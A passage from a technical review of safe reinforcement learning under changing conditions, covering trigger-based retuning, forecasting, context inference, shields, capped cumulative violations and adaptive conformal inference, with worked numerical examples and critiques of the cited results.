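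Anyone who prefers a drift bound, as in TVSafeOpt, can object that a trigger may not fire reliably and that Holzapfel and colleagues simply assume it will (their second assumption). The objection is strongest while the agent is exploring, because SafeOpt then favours settings with a large s(x), which makes the trigger least sensitive during the riskiest part of the run. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the threshold is much smaller once the agent has settled on its best setting. For systems that cannot meet the second assumption, they suggest adding a method that intervenes to prevent a crash.

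### The quadcopter tests

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO on the Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter, in simulation and in the air. The agent tuned four numbers in the position controller, with the manufacturer's firmware settings as the backup. Each trial was a flight around a course, scored by how close the quadcopter came to a series of waypoints.

They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt. One stopped exploring after a fixed number of flights, as ETSO does, and kept the best setting it had found. The other never stopped exploring. In every test, the change came after the first version had stopped exploring.

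When the course changed from a figure eight to an hourglass, performance hardly dropped. The trigger did not fire, and in simulation all three methods gave similar results. When the new course also required changes in altitude, ETSO detected the change, retuned the controller and outperformed both forms of SafeOpt in simulation.

The third kind of change was more dangerous. Holzapfel and colleagues multiplied the gains of the attitude controller, which keeps the aircraft at the right angle, by a factor below 1. This has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong value for the aircraft's moment of inertia. In simulation, with a factor of 0.65, the version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in 50 of 50 runs. Neither ETSO nor the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring ever crashed. The crashes therefore came from continuing to explore with a stale safe set, and an agent could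 have avoided them without any trigger by keeping a good setting. In this test, ETSO's benefit was that it could resume tuning after the change and so fly better.

On the real quadcopter, with a factor of 0.40, each form of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs and ETSO in none. The difference is in the same direction but is statistically weak. If ETSO and one form of SafeOpt were equally likely to crash, and two of their 20 runs ended in crashes, there would still be a 24% chance that both were SafeOpt runs.

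### Forecasting before each change of policy

A trigger responds to a change that has already happened, and a gradual change may never produce a reading surprising enough to set it off. Chandak and colleagues propose extrapolating from past results to handle gradual change. Their algorithm, SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary Settings), decides whether to replace the current policy, such as a doctor's original prescription for a patient. A new policy counts as safe if it will perform at least as well as the current one in a chosen future episode, and SPIN is designed to meet this standard with probability at least 1 − α.

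SPIN first estimates how well the new policy would have done in each past episode, although the agent was following other policies at the time. It does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to rewards that followed actions the new policy favours. If βᵢ is the policy the agent followed in episode i, the estimate for a policy π is

v̂(π, i) = Σₜ γᵗRₜ · [π(A₀|S₀)/βᵢ(A₀|S₀)] · … · [π(Aₜ|Sₜ)/βᵢ(Aₜ|Sₜ)]

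where Sₜ, Aₜ and Rₜ are the state, action and reward at step t. For example, suppose the agent took two actions that the old policy chose with probability 0.5 each and the new one would choose with probability 0.8 each. The reward after the second action then counts 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy gave every action some chance, but a product of many such ratios can become very large or very small, so single estimates are often far off.

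The second step is to fit a curve to these estimates over time and extend it to the future episode. Chandak and colleagues assume that a policy's performance is a weighted sum of known functions of time, such as sine and cosine waves, plus independent noise. A method that assumes a fixed world would fit a horizontal line instead.

The agent also needs to estimate how far the forecast could be wrong, and it has only one history to work from. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, which takes the gap between each estimate and the fitted curve, flips the sign of each gap at random, and adds the gaps back to the curve to create an artificial history. SPIN then fits a new curve to this history and makes a new forecast. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast depends on chance. The wild bootstrap suits this problem because it works even when some episodes are much noisier than others, which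 is likely with importance sampling.

Finally, SPIN adopts the new policy only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the current policy, with a risk of α/2 for each bound. For example, the agent switches if the forecast is 6 to 9 for the new policy and 4 to 5.5 for the current one, but keeps the current policy if that policy's interval reaches 6.5. SPIN reserves part of the data for this test because a search through many policies is likely to find one that looks good by chance. To save data, it reuses the reserved part in later tests, which makes them less independent than the theory requires.

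Chandak and colleagues tried SPIN with α = 5% on two simulated problems. In the first, a recommender system serves a user whose interest in each product rises and falls with the seasons. The second uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the patient's sensitivity to insulin varies over time and each episode is one day. They ran each problem at four speeds of change, with speed 0 for a fixed world, and averaged over 1,000 choices of the algorithm's settings so that the results would not depend on expert tuning. For the recommender, they report how often the agent ended up with a policy worse than the known safe one, and the average improvement over that policy:

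| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Failures, safety test that assumes a fixed world | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Failures, forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Improvement, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement, safety test that assumes a fixed world | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
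| Improvement, forecast without a safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A forecast alone is not enough, since failure rates were high without a safety test. In the diabetes problem, SPIN kept its failure rate near the 5% target, while the method that assumed a fixed world failed far more often for a similar average improvement. The diabetes problem was a harder test because policy performance there may not follow the kind of curve that SPIN assumes.

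The method that assumed a fixed world failed most often at the slowest nonzero speed of change. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the estimates more scattered, so the method's intervals widen and it keeps the known policy more often. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow even though the conclusions drawn from them are out of date. An engineer therefore cannot dismiss staleness just because a system changes slowly.

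SPIN's failure rate went slightly above 5% at the two higher speeds, and the theorem about its intervals holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit. The method also requires passive change, so it does not cover a patient whose body changes because of the treatment, and it gives no guarantee if performance changes abruptly. SPIN also defines safety relative to the doctor's original dose. If that dose is becoming harmful and SPIN cannot show that another will be better, it keeps the original dose and still meets its guarantee.

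### Inferring the conditions from their effects

After an alarm, ETSO learns the new conditions almost from nothing. An agent trained under many kinds of conditions may need only a few steps to identify which kind it faces. Researchers call these hidden conditions the context, which for a walking robot might be the friction of the floor and the weight of its load.

Chen, Liu and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called CASRL, in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021). One of their examples is a robot that must hand medicine to patients without touching them, even though patients move in different ways. In their setting, the context can change only at the start of an episode.

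CASRL first predicts the result of an action with a fixed model taken from physics or a simulator. A neural network then adds a correction based on the episode so far and estimates how uncertain that correction is. Unsafe events are rare in the training data, so Chen and colleagues make sure that the network trains on the few there are.

To choose an action, the agent samples many sequences of actions and simulates each one several times. A sequence gets a penalty for every step at which the chance of an unsafe state exceeds a set limit. The penalty is at least the largest possible reward times the length of the task, so no amount of reward can make up for it. The agent ranks each sequence by the average of its worst outcomes, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again.

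At the start of an episode, the network has no recent events to infer the context from. CASRL therefore applies the same penalty to sequences that look unsafe under the fixed model alone. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered the rate of violations, especially early in training. They tested the method on a more complex task and on a cart that has to swing up a pole, where the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass changed with every episode. They report that it was safer and more robust than existing methods.

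The agent in these tests knew from the start which states were unsafe. Only its knowledge of which actions lead to those states could go stale. If a change made a previously harmless state dangerous, this method would not detect it.

Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, add an explicit allowance for wrong predictions. A shield is a program that checks the actions a policy proposes and blocks those that look unsafe. Theirs predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions:

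ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

Neural networks learn the functions g₁ to g_k before deployment. During operation, the agent only has to find the weights b₁ to b_k that best fit the movements it recently observed. This is a small least-squares problem, so the agent can solve it again as new observations arrive. The policy also uses the weights as a description of current conditions.

The shield sets an allowance for error, Γ, based on the size of recent prediction errors, an approach called conformal prediction. If the accepted failure rate is 2% and the agent has recorded 99 errors, the basic version sets Γ to the 98th smallest. The next error then has at least a 98% chance of staying within Γ, provided it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version, in which Γ can change with the conditions.

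An action passes if

m(ŝ) − 2KΓ > 0

where m(ŝ) is the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond a minimum, and K is the most that m can change per unit of error. The factor of 2 covers errors about both the robot and its surroundings. With m(ŝ) = 0.5, K = 1 and Γ = 0.1, the score is 0.3 and the action passes. If conditions change, predictions get worse and Γ rises to 0.3, the score falls to −0.1 and the shield blocks the action. The agent thus becomes more cautious without having to decide whether a change has occurred.

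Kwon and colleagues proved that, if a safe action is available at every step, the long-run share of unsafe steps is no higher than the accepted failure rate. The theorem bounds an average over unlimited time under one set of hidden conditions, so it guarantees little about the first steps after a change. At that point, Γ still reflects errors from before the change, and the weights still describe the earlier conditions.

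Kwon and colleagues tested the shield with two simulated robots, each on four tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing an object without hitting obstacles. In training, they scaled gravity and other physical properties by factors between 0.25 and 1.75. The final test had more obstacles and used factors outside that range, from 0.1 to 2.5. The rival methods received the true values of these properties, whereas the shielded agent had to infer them. It still had few violations and earned high reward across the tasks. The shield ran its full check in 6% to 23% of steps, and an episode took at most about 14% more computing time than under one of the rival methods.

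These results show that an agent can cope with conditions somewhat outside its training. But the properties varied only between episodes, so the results don't show how the agent would fare if the floor became slippery halfway through an episode.

### Forecast change as a reason for caution

An agent that can infer the context can also try to forecast it and take precautions before conditions become dangerous. It then has to decide how large a forecast change must be to warrant precautions. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy proposes comparing the forecast change with changes the agent has recovered from before.

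A neural network summarizes the recent past as a point in an abstract space where similar conditions lie close together. A second network forecasts where that point will be ten updates later, and A is the distance between the current and forecast points. During training, the designer records the distances from which the agent recovered, meaning that its rate of violations fell below a chosen level within a set time. The recovery capacity C is a high quantile of those distances, close to the largest. If A/C is above 1, the forecast change is larger than the agent has been shown to handle.

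The agent can then use a shield that lowers its risk limit from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(A/C − 1), where λ controls how strongly the shield reacts. With C = 2, A = 3, τ₀ = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the limit drops from 0.4 to 0.3. The agent can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions during training, so that it learns a more cautious policy.

This is reasonable, because how dangerous a change is depends on how well the agent can deal with it. But the measure of capacity is flawed because it uses only the changes from which the agent recovered. Suppose the agent recovered from all ten changes of size 1 but from only one of ten changes of size 4. The record then contains ten 1s and one 4, and a sufficiently high quantile gives C = 4, although the agent failed to recover from nine of the ten changes of that size.

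Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated driving task in which a car merges onto a highway. Traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise changed together, with a 50% chance of a change at each step. The results are averages over ten runs, given as the share of steps with a violation:

| | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000 steps |
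|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

All three versions had fewer violations than the unprotected agent, but either some of the figures or the stated lengths of the periods must be wrong. For the versions with only a penalty or only a shield, the average over periods of 1,000 steps is higher than the figure for the worst such period, which is impossible.

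The test is also a poor match for the claim. The environment changes every two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contain about 500 others, and the test cannot show recovery from any single change. The unprotected agent had no shield at all, so the improvement might come from having any shield rather than from comparing forecast change with the capacity to recover.

The related paper *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) includes a fairer comparison. It uses the same driving task to test a method called LILAC+. LILAC+ adjusts limits such as the minimum gap to the next car according to present and forecast traffic, and tightens them further when the forecast change exceeds the agent's capacity. This capacity is the largest recent change after which the agent returned to permitted actions without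 using its emergency action. LILAC+ also spreads a budget for total safety cost over the remaining steps.

| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints remove 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removes about two thirds of those that remain, but earns 8% less reward than fixed constraints do. The paper reports an average of 1.55 violations over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Whole-number counts that average 1.55 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so each run's figure is presumably an average over many episodes.

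More importantly, the part of LILAC+ that identifies the current context reads it directly from the simulator. The test therefore shows that adapting the limits helps an agent that already knows the conditions, but not that the agent could work them out from its own observations. Both papers also use the same simulated merging task, so there is little evidence about how well the criterion works on other problems.

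*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also by Tomashevskiy, covers more road layouts. Its method infers the context from the first steps of each episode and forecasts the contexts of at least ten later episodes. It widens the forecast into a range based on past forecasting errors, then accepts only actions that should keep a safe distance for every context in that range. The safe distance grows with speed. If the rule is 5 metres plus 1 metre for every metre per second of speed, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must stay at least 25 metres from the next vehicle.

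The paper reports substantially fewer collisions, and generally good results on highway, intersection and racetrack layouts that the agent had not seen in training. These tests again use simulated driving. The method assumes that the context follows a pattern the agent can learn from the past, so an unprecedented change would make the forecast fail, just as a jump makes SPIN fail.

### What the agent falls back on

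Detecting or forecasting a change only helps if the agent then has something safer to do. ETSO requires a controller that is safe in every mode, and the Crazyflie's firmware happens to include settings that worked as one in the tests. SPIN goes back to the policy already in use, which it has never shown to be safe in absolute terms. If no action passes the shield of Kwon and colleagues, the agent takes the highest-scoring one, even if its score is negative. The driving agents switch to a cautious emergency action.

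The safety of these fallbacks also depends on conditions. Braking hard may be sensible in light traffic but cause a collision when another car is close behind. In effect, the designer certifies the fallback in advance, and none of these methods lets the agent revoke that certificate. ETSO's corollary requires a backup controller to work in every mode that occurs, including any that engineers did not think to test.

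## The view that total violations should be capped, not each one forbidden

A designer may have neither a reliable drift bound nor a backup controller that works in every condition. On the third view, the agent is then allowed to break the safety limit sometimes, but should keep the total amount of violation under a cap.

The argument for a cap is that the agent cannot always tell when a setting has become dangerous. Suppose two environments have produced the same readings so far, but a setting the agent relies on has just become dangerous in the second and is still safe in the first. The agent cannot tell the environments apart, so it must make the same choice in both. If it uses the setting, it breaks the limit in the second environment. If it refuses, it gives up a safe setting in the first. If nothing limits how the environment can change, the agent faces this choice with every setting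 at every step, so it must either risk violations or stop acting. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) calls it "difficult/impossible" to guarantee little or no violation without knowing how the environment will change.

A cap also gives the agent a goal after a violation. If a rule forbids every violation and the system is already outside the safe region, no action can satisfy the rule. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a controller with a limit on average harm can still work to reduce the damage. Finally, a cap leaves room for exploration. TVSafeOpt stops when its safe set is empty, but an agent allowed some violations can try an action whose certificate has lapsed and may find that it is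 still safe.

### What the cap counts

Most of the theory uses constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), usually with a minimum utility instead of a maximum cost. Utility is anything the agent must supply enough of, such as power to a town. For episode m, let Rₘ be the expected reward of the agent's policy, R*ₘ the highest expected reward of any policy that meets the requirement in that episode, Uₘ the expected utility of the agent's policy, and bₘ the required utility. Ding and Lavaei measure performance over M episodes by two totals:

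dynamic regret = Σₘ (R*ₘ − Rₘ)

constraint violation = max(0, Σₘ (bₘ − Uₘ))

The regret is dynamic because it compares the agent with the best policy for each episode. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run, which may do badly when conditions change. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) notes that the gap between the two measures can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

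The guarantees limit how fast these totals grow. If violation grows as M^(2/3), for example, the total is about 100 after 1,000 episodes and 10,000 after a million, but the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Researchers call such growth sublinear.

The definition of violation adds up all the episodes before replacing a negative result with 0, so slack in one episode can cancel a breach in another. If nine episodes exceed the requirement by 1 each and the tenth falls short by 9, the total violation is 0. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also uses a stricter measure, the positive violation, which replaces each negative term with 0 before adding and equals 9 in this example. *Doubly-Bounded Queue* calls the two measures soft and hard violation, but even the hard version is a total that may be above zero.

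Ding and Lavaei deliberately chose the version with cancelling. They argue that an agent cannot meet an unknown, changing requirement in every episode, and that in supply chains and energy systems a policy is safe if supply and demand balance in the long run. This argument is reasonable for a warehouse, which can store this week's surplus for next week. It is less convincing for electricity without storage, since extra power on Tuesday does not help a hospital that lost power on Monday. They also cite collision avoidance and automated medical care as motivation, but a later surplus of safety cannot undo the harm in those cases.

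### A price on violations, with regular restarts

Ding and Lavaei's algorithm, PROPD-PPO, puts a price μ on each unit of missing utility and looks for a policy that maximizes

Rₘ + μ·(Uₘ − bₘ)

The method is called primal-dual because it adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) in turn. In each episode, the agent shifts some probability towards actions with a high value of reward plus μ times utility. It then updates the price:

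μ ← μ + η·(bₘ − Ûₘ)

Here Ûₘ is the agent's estimate of its utility and η is a step size. The price cannot fall below 0, and one version of the method also caps it at 2H/κ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and κ is a slack. The designer must know κ, and every episode must have some policy that exceeds the requirement by at least κ.

Suppose the requirement is 10, the agent estimates its utility at 8, and η is 0.1. The price then rises by 0.2 per episode. Consider an action that earns one more unit of reward than the alternative but provides two fewer units of utility. At a price of 0.2, the action is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 more than the alternative, so the agent favours it. After three such episodes, the price is 0.6 and the action is worth 0.2 less than the alternative. The agent thus learns to respect the limit through its own violations. It may also learn slowly, because the theorem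 sets η to 1/√M. In a run of a million episodes, η is 0.001 and the agent takes more than 250 such episodes to prefer the alternative.

The estimate Ûₘ is optimistic because the agent adds a bonus to its estimates of reward and utility, and the bonus is larger for actions it has rarely tried. The agent therefore tends to overrate the safety of untested actions, which gives it a reason to test them, whereas a pessimistic agent treats them as dangerous.

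The agent copes with change by restarting. At regular intervals it discards its old data, and at intervals that may differ from these it resets its policy. The intervals get shorter as the variation budget grows. When the designer knows the slack, the policy resets every

(M / (V + P))^(2/3)

episodes, where V is the variation budget and P is the total change in the best policy from one episode to the next. The method needs P as well because a small change in the environment can make a completely different policy the best one. With a million episodes and V + P = 1, the policy resets every 10,000 episodes. With V + P = 8, it resets every 2,500.

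After each reset, a PROPD-PPO agent chooses among all its actions with equal probability for one episode, so any dangerous action is as likely as any safe one. An agent that follows SafeOpt would never do this.

For a problem with finitely many states and actions, regret and violation both grow at most as

M^(2/3) · (V + P)^(1/3) / κ

times factors for the size of the problem. If V + P is eight times as large, the bound doubles. Divided by M, the bound becomes an average per episode that depends on the rate of change, (V + P)/M. If the environment changes at a steady rate, the average does not shrink however long the agent learns. Changing a thousand times more slowly reduces it only by a factor of ten.

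The second version of the method does not need the slack, but the designer must know how much the constraint and the transition probabilities can change between restarts. The designer can let regret and violation both grow as M^(3/4), or slow the growth of regret to M^(2/3) and let violation grow as M^(5/6). Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for systems with a forecast, such as one of power demand. In both versions, the agent needs V and P or upper bounds on them, so the cap still depends on an assumption about change that does not come from the data.

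### What "zero violation" means

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, report a stronger result, with sublinear regret and zero constraint violation. Their method saves memory and computation by being model-free, meaning that the agent does not estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. Instead, the agent keeps running estimates of future reward and future utility for each state, action and step, and adjusts them towards what it observes.

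The algorithm, Non-stationary Triple-Q, divides the run into frames of M^0.6/V^(2/3) episodes. At the end of each frame, it resets its estimates and updates a debt Z:

Z ← max(0, Z + b + ε − average estimated utility in the frame)

The agent favours actions with a high value of reward plus Z/η times utility, where Z is the debt, so a larger debt gives utility more weight. That weight stays fixed within each frame, which lasts about 4,000 episodes in a run of a million with V = 1.

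The zero total violation comes from ε, an extra requirement added to the real one. Suppose the agent falls short of the real requirement by 3 in each of its first 100 episodes, then exceeds it by 0.5 in each of the next 600. Its total violation over the 700 episodes is 0, although it broke the limit 100 times. Wei and colleagues define violation as an expected total that includes negative terms, so slack in some episodes can cancel breaches in others. Because the total is averaged over possible runs, a lucky run can also make up for a bad one.

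Zero violation also holds only for sufficiently long runs. In a tiny problem with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a slack of 1, the theorem's condition requires about 7 × 10⁴² episodes. Proofs of this kind often use very loose constants, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. In a simulated grid world, Wei and colleagues found that the algorithm soon satisfied the constraint, while one that ignored constraints and one that ignored change both failed to. This is some evidence that the method works, but the theorem does not cover runs of practical length.

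The theorem also requires that the largest change in any frame, multiplied by the number of frames, not exceed V. The change must therefore be spread fairly evenly over the run. A single jump that uses up the whole budget violates this condition unless the designer sets V far above the actual total, which makes the regret bound much weaker. This removes much of the usual appeal of a variation budget, which is that change can happen at any time.

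### When nobody knows the budget

Wei and colleagues also let the agent learn a suitable value of V. They divide the run into epochs of M^(5/9) episodes and list candidate values. At the start of each epoch, the agent picks a candidate and runs Non-stationary Triple-Q as if that value were correct. Afterwards, it raises or lowers the probability of picking that candidate again using Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options whose rewards may change arbitrarily. The approach is called "bandit over bandit" because one learning algorithm selects the settings of another.

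The difficulty is scoring each candidate budget. If the score counted only reward, the agent would favour budgets that led it to break the constraint. If every candidate that broke the constraint scored 0, the agent could not distinguish a slight breach from a severe one. Wei and colleagues therefore always include utility in the score with a small weight, and add the reward only if the epoch met its requirement.

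The price of not knowing V is higher regret, and the agent must also live with each wrong guess for a whole epoch. In a run of a billion episodes, an epoch lasts 100,000. The methods compare as follows, with every bound also growing with the cube root of the amount of change:

| | Total change known? | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known slack | Yes | M^(2/3) | M^(2/3) |
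| Ding and Lavaei, known change between restarts | Yes | M^(2/3) to M^(3/4) | M^(5/6) to M^(3/4) |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | M^(4/5) | 0 in very long runs |
| Wei and colleagues | No | M^(8/9) | 0 in very long runs |

Researchers have since worked on both weaknesses. For problems where actions have no after-effects, *Bandits in Flux* (2026) bounds dynamic regret and cumulative violation without tuning the algorithm in advance to the amount of drift. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm that bounds the positive violation, which counts breaches without letting slack offset them. Its bound grows as √T + C over T rounds, where C measures how much the rewards and constraints change. With T = 10,000 and C = 50, that is about 150, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some limit on change is still necessary, because no algorithm can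 keep both regret and violation sublinear when an adversary chooses the constraints.

### Why these methods are optimistic

An optimistic agent picks the most favourable model of the environment that its data leave plausible and acts as if it were true. The agent does well if the model is right, and otherwise its own actions produce the data that correct it. Optimism also helps in a changing environment because old data count for less, so an action the agent has neglected starts to look promising again and the agent re-tests it without a separate schedule.

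Forgetting old data is not always enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) shows how it can fail when actions have after-effects. The paper's example amounts to two rooms joined by a door, with two buttons in each room. At any time, one button in each room moves the agent to the other room and the other button does nothing, so the agent can always cross in one step. The buttons swap roles from time to time.

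Suppose the buttons swap every 100 steps and the agent learns from its last 400 steps. By bad luck, it keeps pressing the button that currently does nothing. In the first room, it presses one button 101 times and crosses once, and later presses the other button 99 times without crossing. The same happens in the second room. Averaging over the 400 steps gives an estimate that crossing takes about 101 attempts, which was not true of the environment at any step.

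Ordinary optimism only partly corrects the error. The agent can allow for sampling error by assuming a somewhat higher chance of crossing, but this allowance shrinks as data accumulate. Cheung and colleagues prove that even the most favourable model in the confidence region can have a crossing time that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps remembered. The usual regret bound weakens because it depends on that crossing time. This shows only that the standard proof fails, and the algorithm may still do well in many environments.

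Their repair, confidence widening, deliberately enlarges the region to include models whose transition probabilities differ from the data by a further amount w in total. With w = 0.2, a model can move 0.1 of probability from staying to crossing. Even without the ordinary allowance for sampling error, this raises the modeled chance of crossing from 1% to 11% and cuts the expected crossing time from 101 steps to about nine.

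The proof then has two cases. If the environment has changed little over the remembered period, the widened region contains a model close to the truth, and optimistic planning works. If the environment has changed by more than w, the change has used up at least w of the variation budget. With a budget of 2 and w = 0.2, this can happen only about ten times, and each occasion affects a limited stretch of the run. If w is too large, the agent wastes time acting on implausibly optimistic models, so the best value depends on the budget. When the budget is unknown, Cheung and colleagues use a second algorithm to choose both w and the length of the memory, and obtain the same order of regret.

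TVSafeOpt also widens its intervals to allow for change, but with the opposite effect. Suppose an agent widens the interval for an action's safety measure from [0.1, 0.5] to [−0.1, 0.7]. TVSafeOpt uses the lower end, which is now negative, so the action loses its certificate and the safe set shrinks. An optimistic agent uses the upper end, so the action looks more attractive than before.

Cheung and colleagues' algorithm has no safety constraint, but methods that cap total violations apply the same idea to safety. Wei and colleagues add an allowance for drift to their estimates of both reward and utility. Ding and Lavaei do the same for utility in the version without a known slack, because the Lagrange multiplier scales any error in the utility estimate and has no upper limit without a known slack. The extra optimism makes it possible to prove low regret, but it also leads the algorithms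 to try actions that may have become unsafe.

### Controlling the long-run error rate

Some guarantees of this kind need no variation budget. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) consider an agent that makes one prediction per step, with an allowance for error, and then sees the true value. The allowance is a percentile of past prediction errors, such as the 95th for a target error rate of 5%, as in the ordinary conformal prediction that the shield of Kwon and colleagues builds on.

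Adaptive conformal inference changes the percentile as it goes. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the level the agent uses at step t, so that the allowance is the 100(1 − αₜ)th percentile of past errors. Let errₜ be 1 if the true value falls outside the allowance and 0 otherwise. With step size η, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η·(α − errₜ)

With α = 5%, α₁ = 5% and η = 0.01, an error lowers the level from 5% to 4.05%, so the allowance grows. A correct prediction raises the level to 5.05%, so the allowance shrinks slightly. This resembles the penalty on violations, since both methods move one number up or down depending on whether past results were worse or better than required.

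Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (T·η)

whatever process generates the data. The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the allowance becomes infinite, so the next prediction cannot be wrong and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, no value counts as correct, so the next prediction is an error and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. If there were many more or many fewer errors than the target, it would have moved outside that range.

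After 10,000 steps in the example, the bound is (0.95 + 0.01)/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.0096, or just under one percentage point. The average error must therefore lie between 4.04% and 5.96%, or 404 to 596 errors. For about the first 100 steps, the bound is too wide to exclude any error rate.

The errors may also cluster. Suppose the first 1,900 predictions are all correct, perhaps because conditions keep getting easier. The level rises by 0.0005 with each one and reaches 1, which leaves almost no allowance for error. If conditions suddenly get worse, each error lowers the level by only 0.0095, so the agent can make 106 errors in a row before its allowance becomes infinite. The error rate over all 2,006 steps is still 5.3%, close to the target. This is a worst case, but it shows that a long safe period can leave the agent badly prepared for a change.

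A larger step size makes the allowance respond faster to change but also swing more widely. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. In one, they predicted the volatility of share prices with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed method failed badly for Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near its target. In the other, they predicted vote totals in about 3,000 American counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method lost accuracy whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive one again stayed near its target.

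These tests show that the method can follow real changes, but the predictions did not affect the share prices or the votes. A robot's predictions affect what it does next, and therefore what it must predict later. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) does more to address clustering, giving bounds on accuracy over shorter periods that adapt to the size of the change even when that size is unknown. These bounds need additional smoothness assumptions.

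### From prediction errors to safe control

To use the method for control, a designer has to relate prediction errors to danger. Kwon and colleagues' shield does this with a limit on how much the safety margin can change per unit of error, and *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) takes the same approach.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the method to decide when a robot should switch to a learned backup policy. A neural network gives each action a safety value, which should be positive if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards. After each step, the robot computes an updated value from its new observation and records how much too high the first value was. Adaptive conformal inference turns these overestimates into an allowance. The ordinary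 policy may act only if its action's safety value exceeds this allowance plus a fixed margin. Otherwise the backup takes over.

In two simulated navigation tasks, one of them with a car, this filter led to fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike those in training. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, limits the long-run share of steps at which the ordinary policy brings the robot to a state with too low a safety value.

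But that value comes from the network, so the guarantee does not directly cover real accidents. If a change makes the network rate dangerous states as safe, and its successive ratings agree, the measured error can stay low while the robot crashes. Huriot and colleagues have to assume that the network's observed errors correlate with changes in actual safety. They do not certify the backup policy as safe, and it uses the same network.

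The infinite allowance is another reason that correct predictions don't guarantee safety. When the level falls below 0, the next prediction counts as correct because the allowance includes every possible value. The robot must still do something, but no ordinary action can clear an infinite threshold. In the filter of Huriot and colleagues, the backup takes over at this point, and the error count improves whether or not the backup avoids an accident.

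Wu and colleagues address a different weakness, which they call severity-blindness. The standard rule makes the same correction after a near miss as after a catastrophe. They replace errₜ with

errₜ·(1 + λ·cₜ)

where cₜ is the cost of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ controls how much severity matters. With α = 5%, η = 0.01 and λ = 10, a wrong prediction without a violation lowers the level by 0.0095. A wrong prediction with a violation of cost 0.8 lowers it by 0.0895, more than nine times as much. Wu and colleagues prove bounds on both the frequency of violations and their average cost, and in their experiments both were substantially lower than under the standard rule. The stronger correction still comes after the severe violation, so it can only make the next one less likely.

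Changing the policy can itself invalidate the bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) considers controllers that use a fixed conformal bound on a learned model's error. The bound comes from trajectories under one policy, but the controller built with it follows different trajectories, so the guarantee no longer applies. The paper's method updates the policy over several episodes, limits how much each update can increase the model's error, and enlarges the bound accordingly. The designer again needs a budget for change, and here derives it by analysing how the trajectories respond to a new policy.

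### A failure that ends the run

The main objection to a cap is that an average gives no protection against a single irreversible failure. If one patient in a thousand dies from an automated treatment, the failure rate is 0.1%, well below a 5% target. The stricter measure of positive violation prevents a good episode from cancelling a bad one, but a sublinear total still allows serious breaches, particularly early on.

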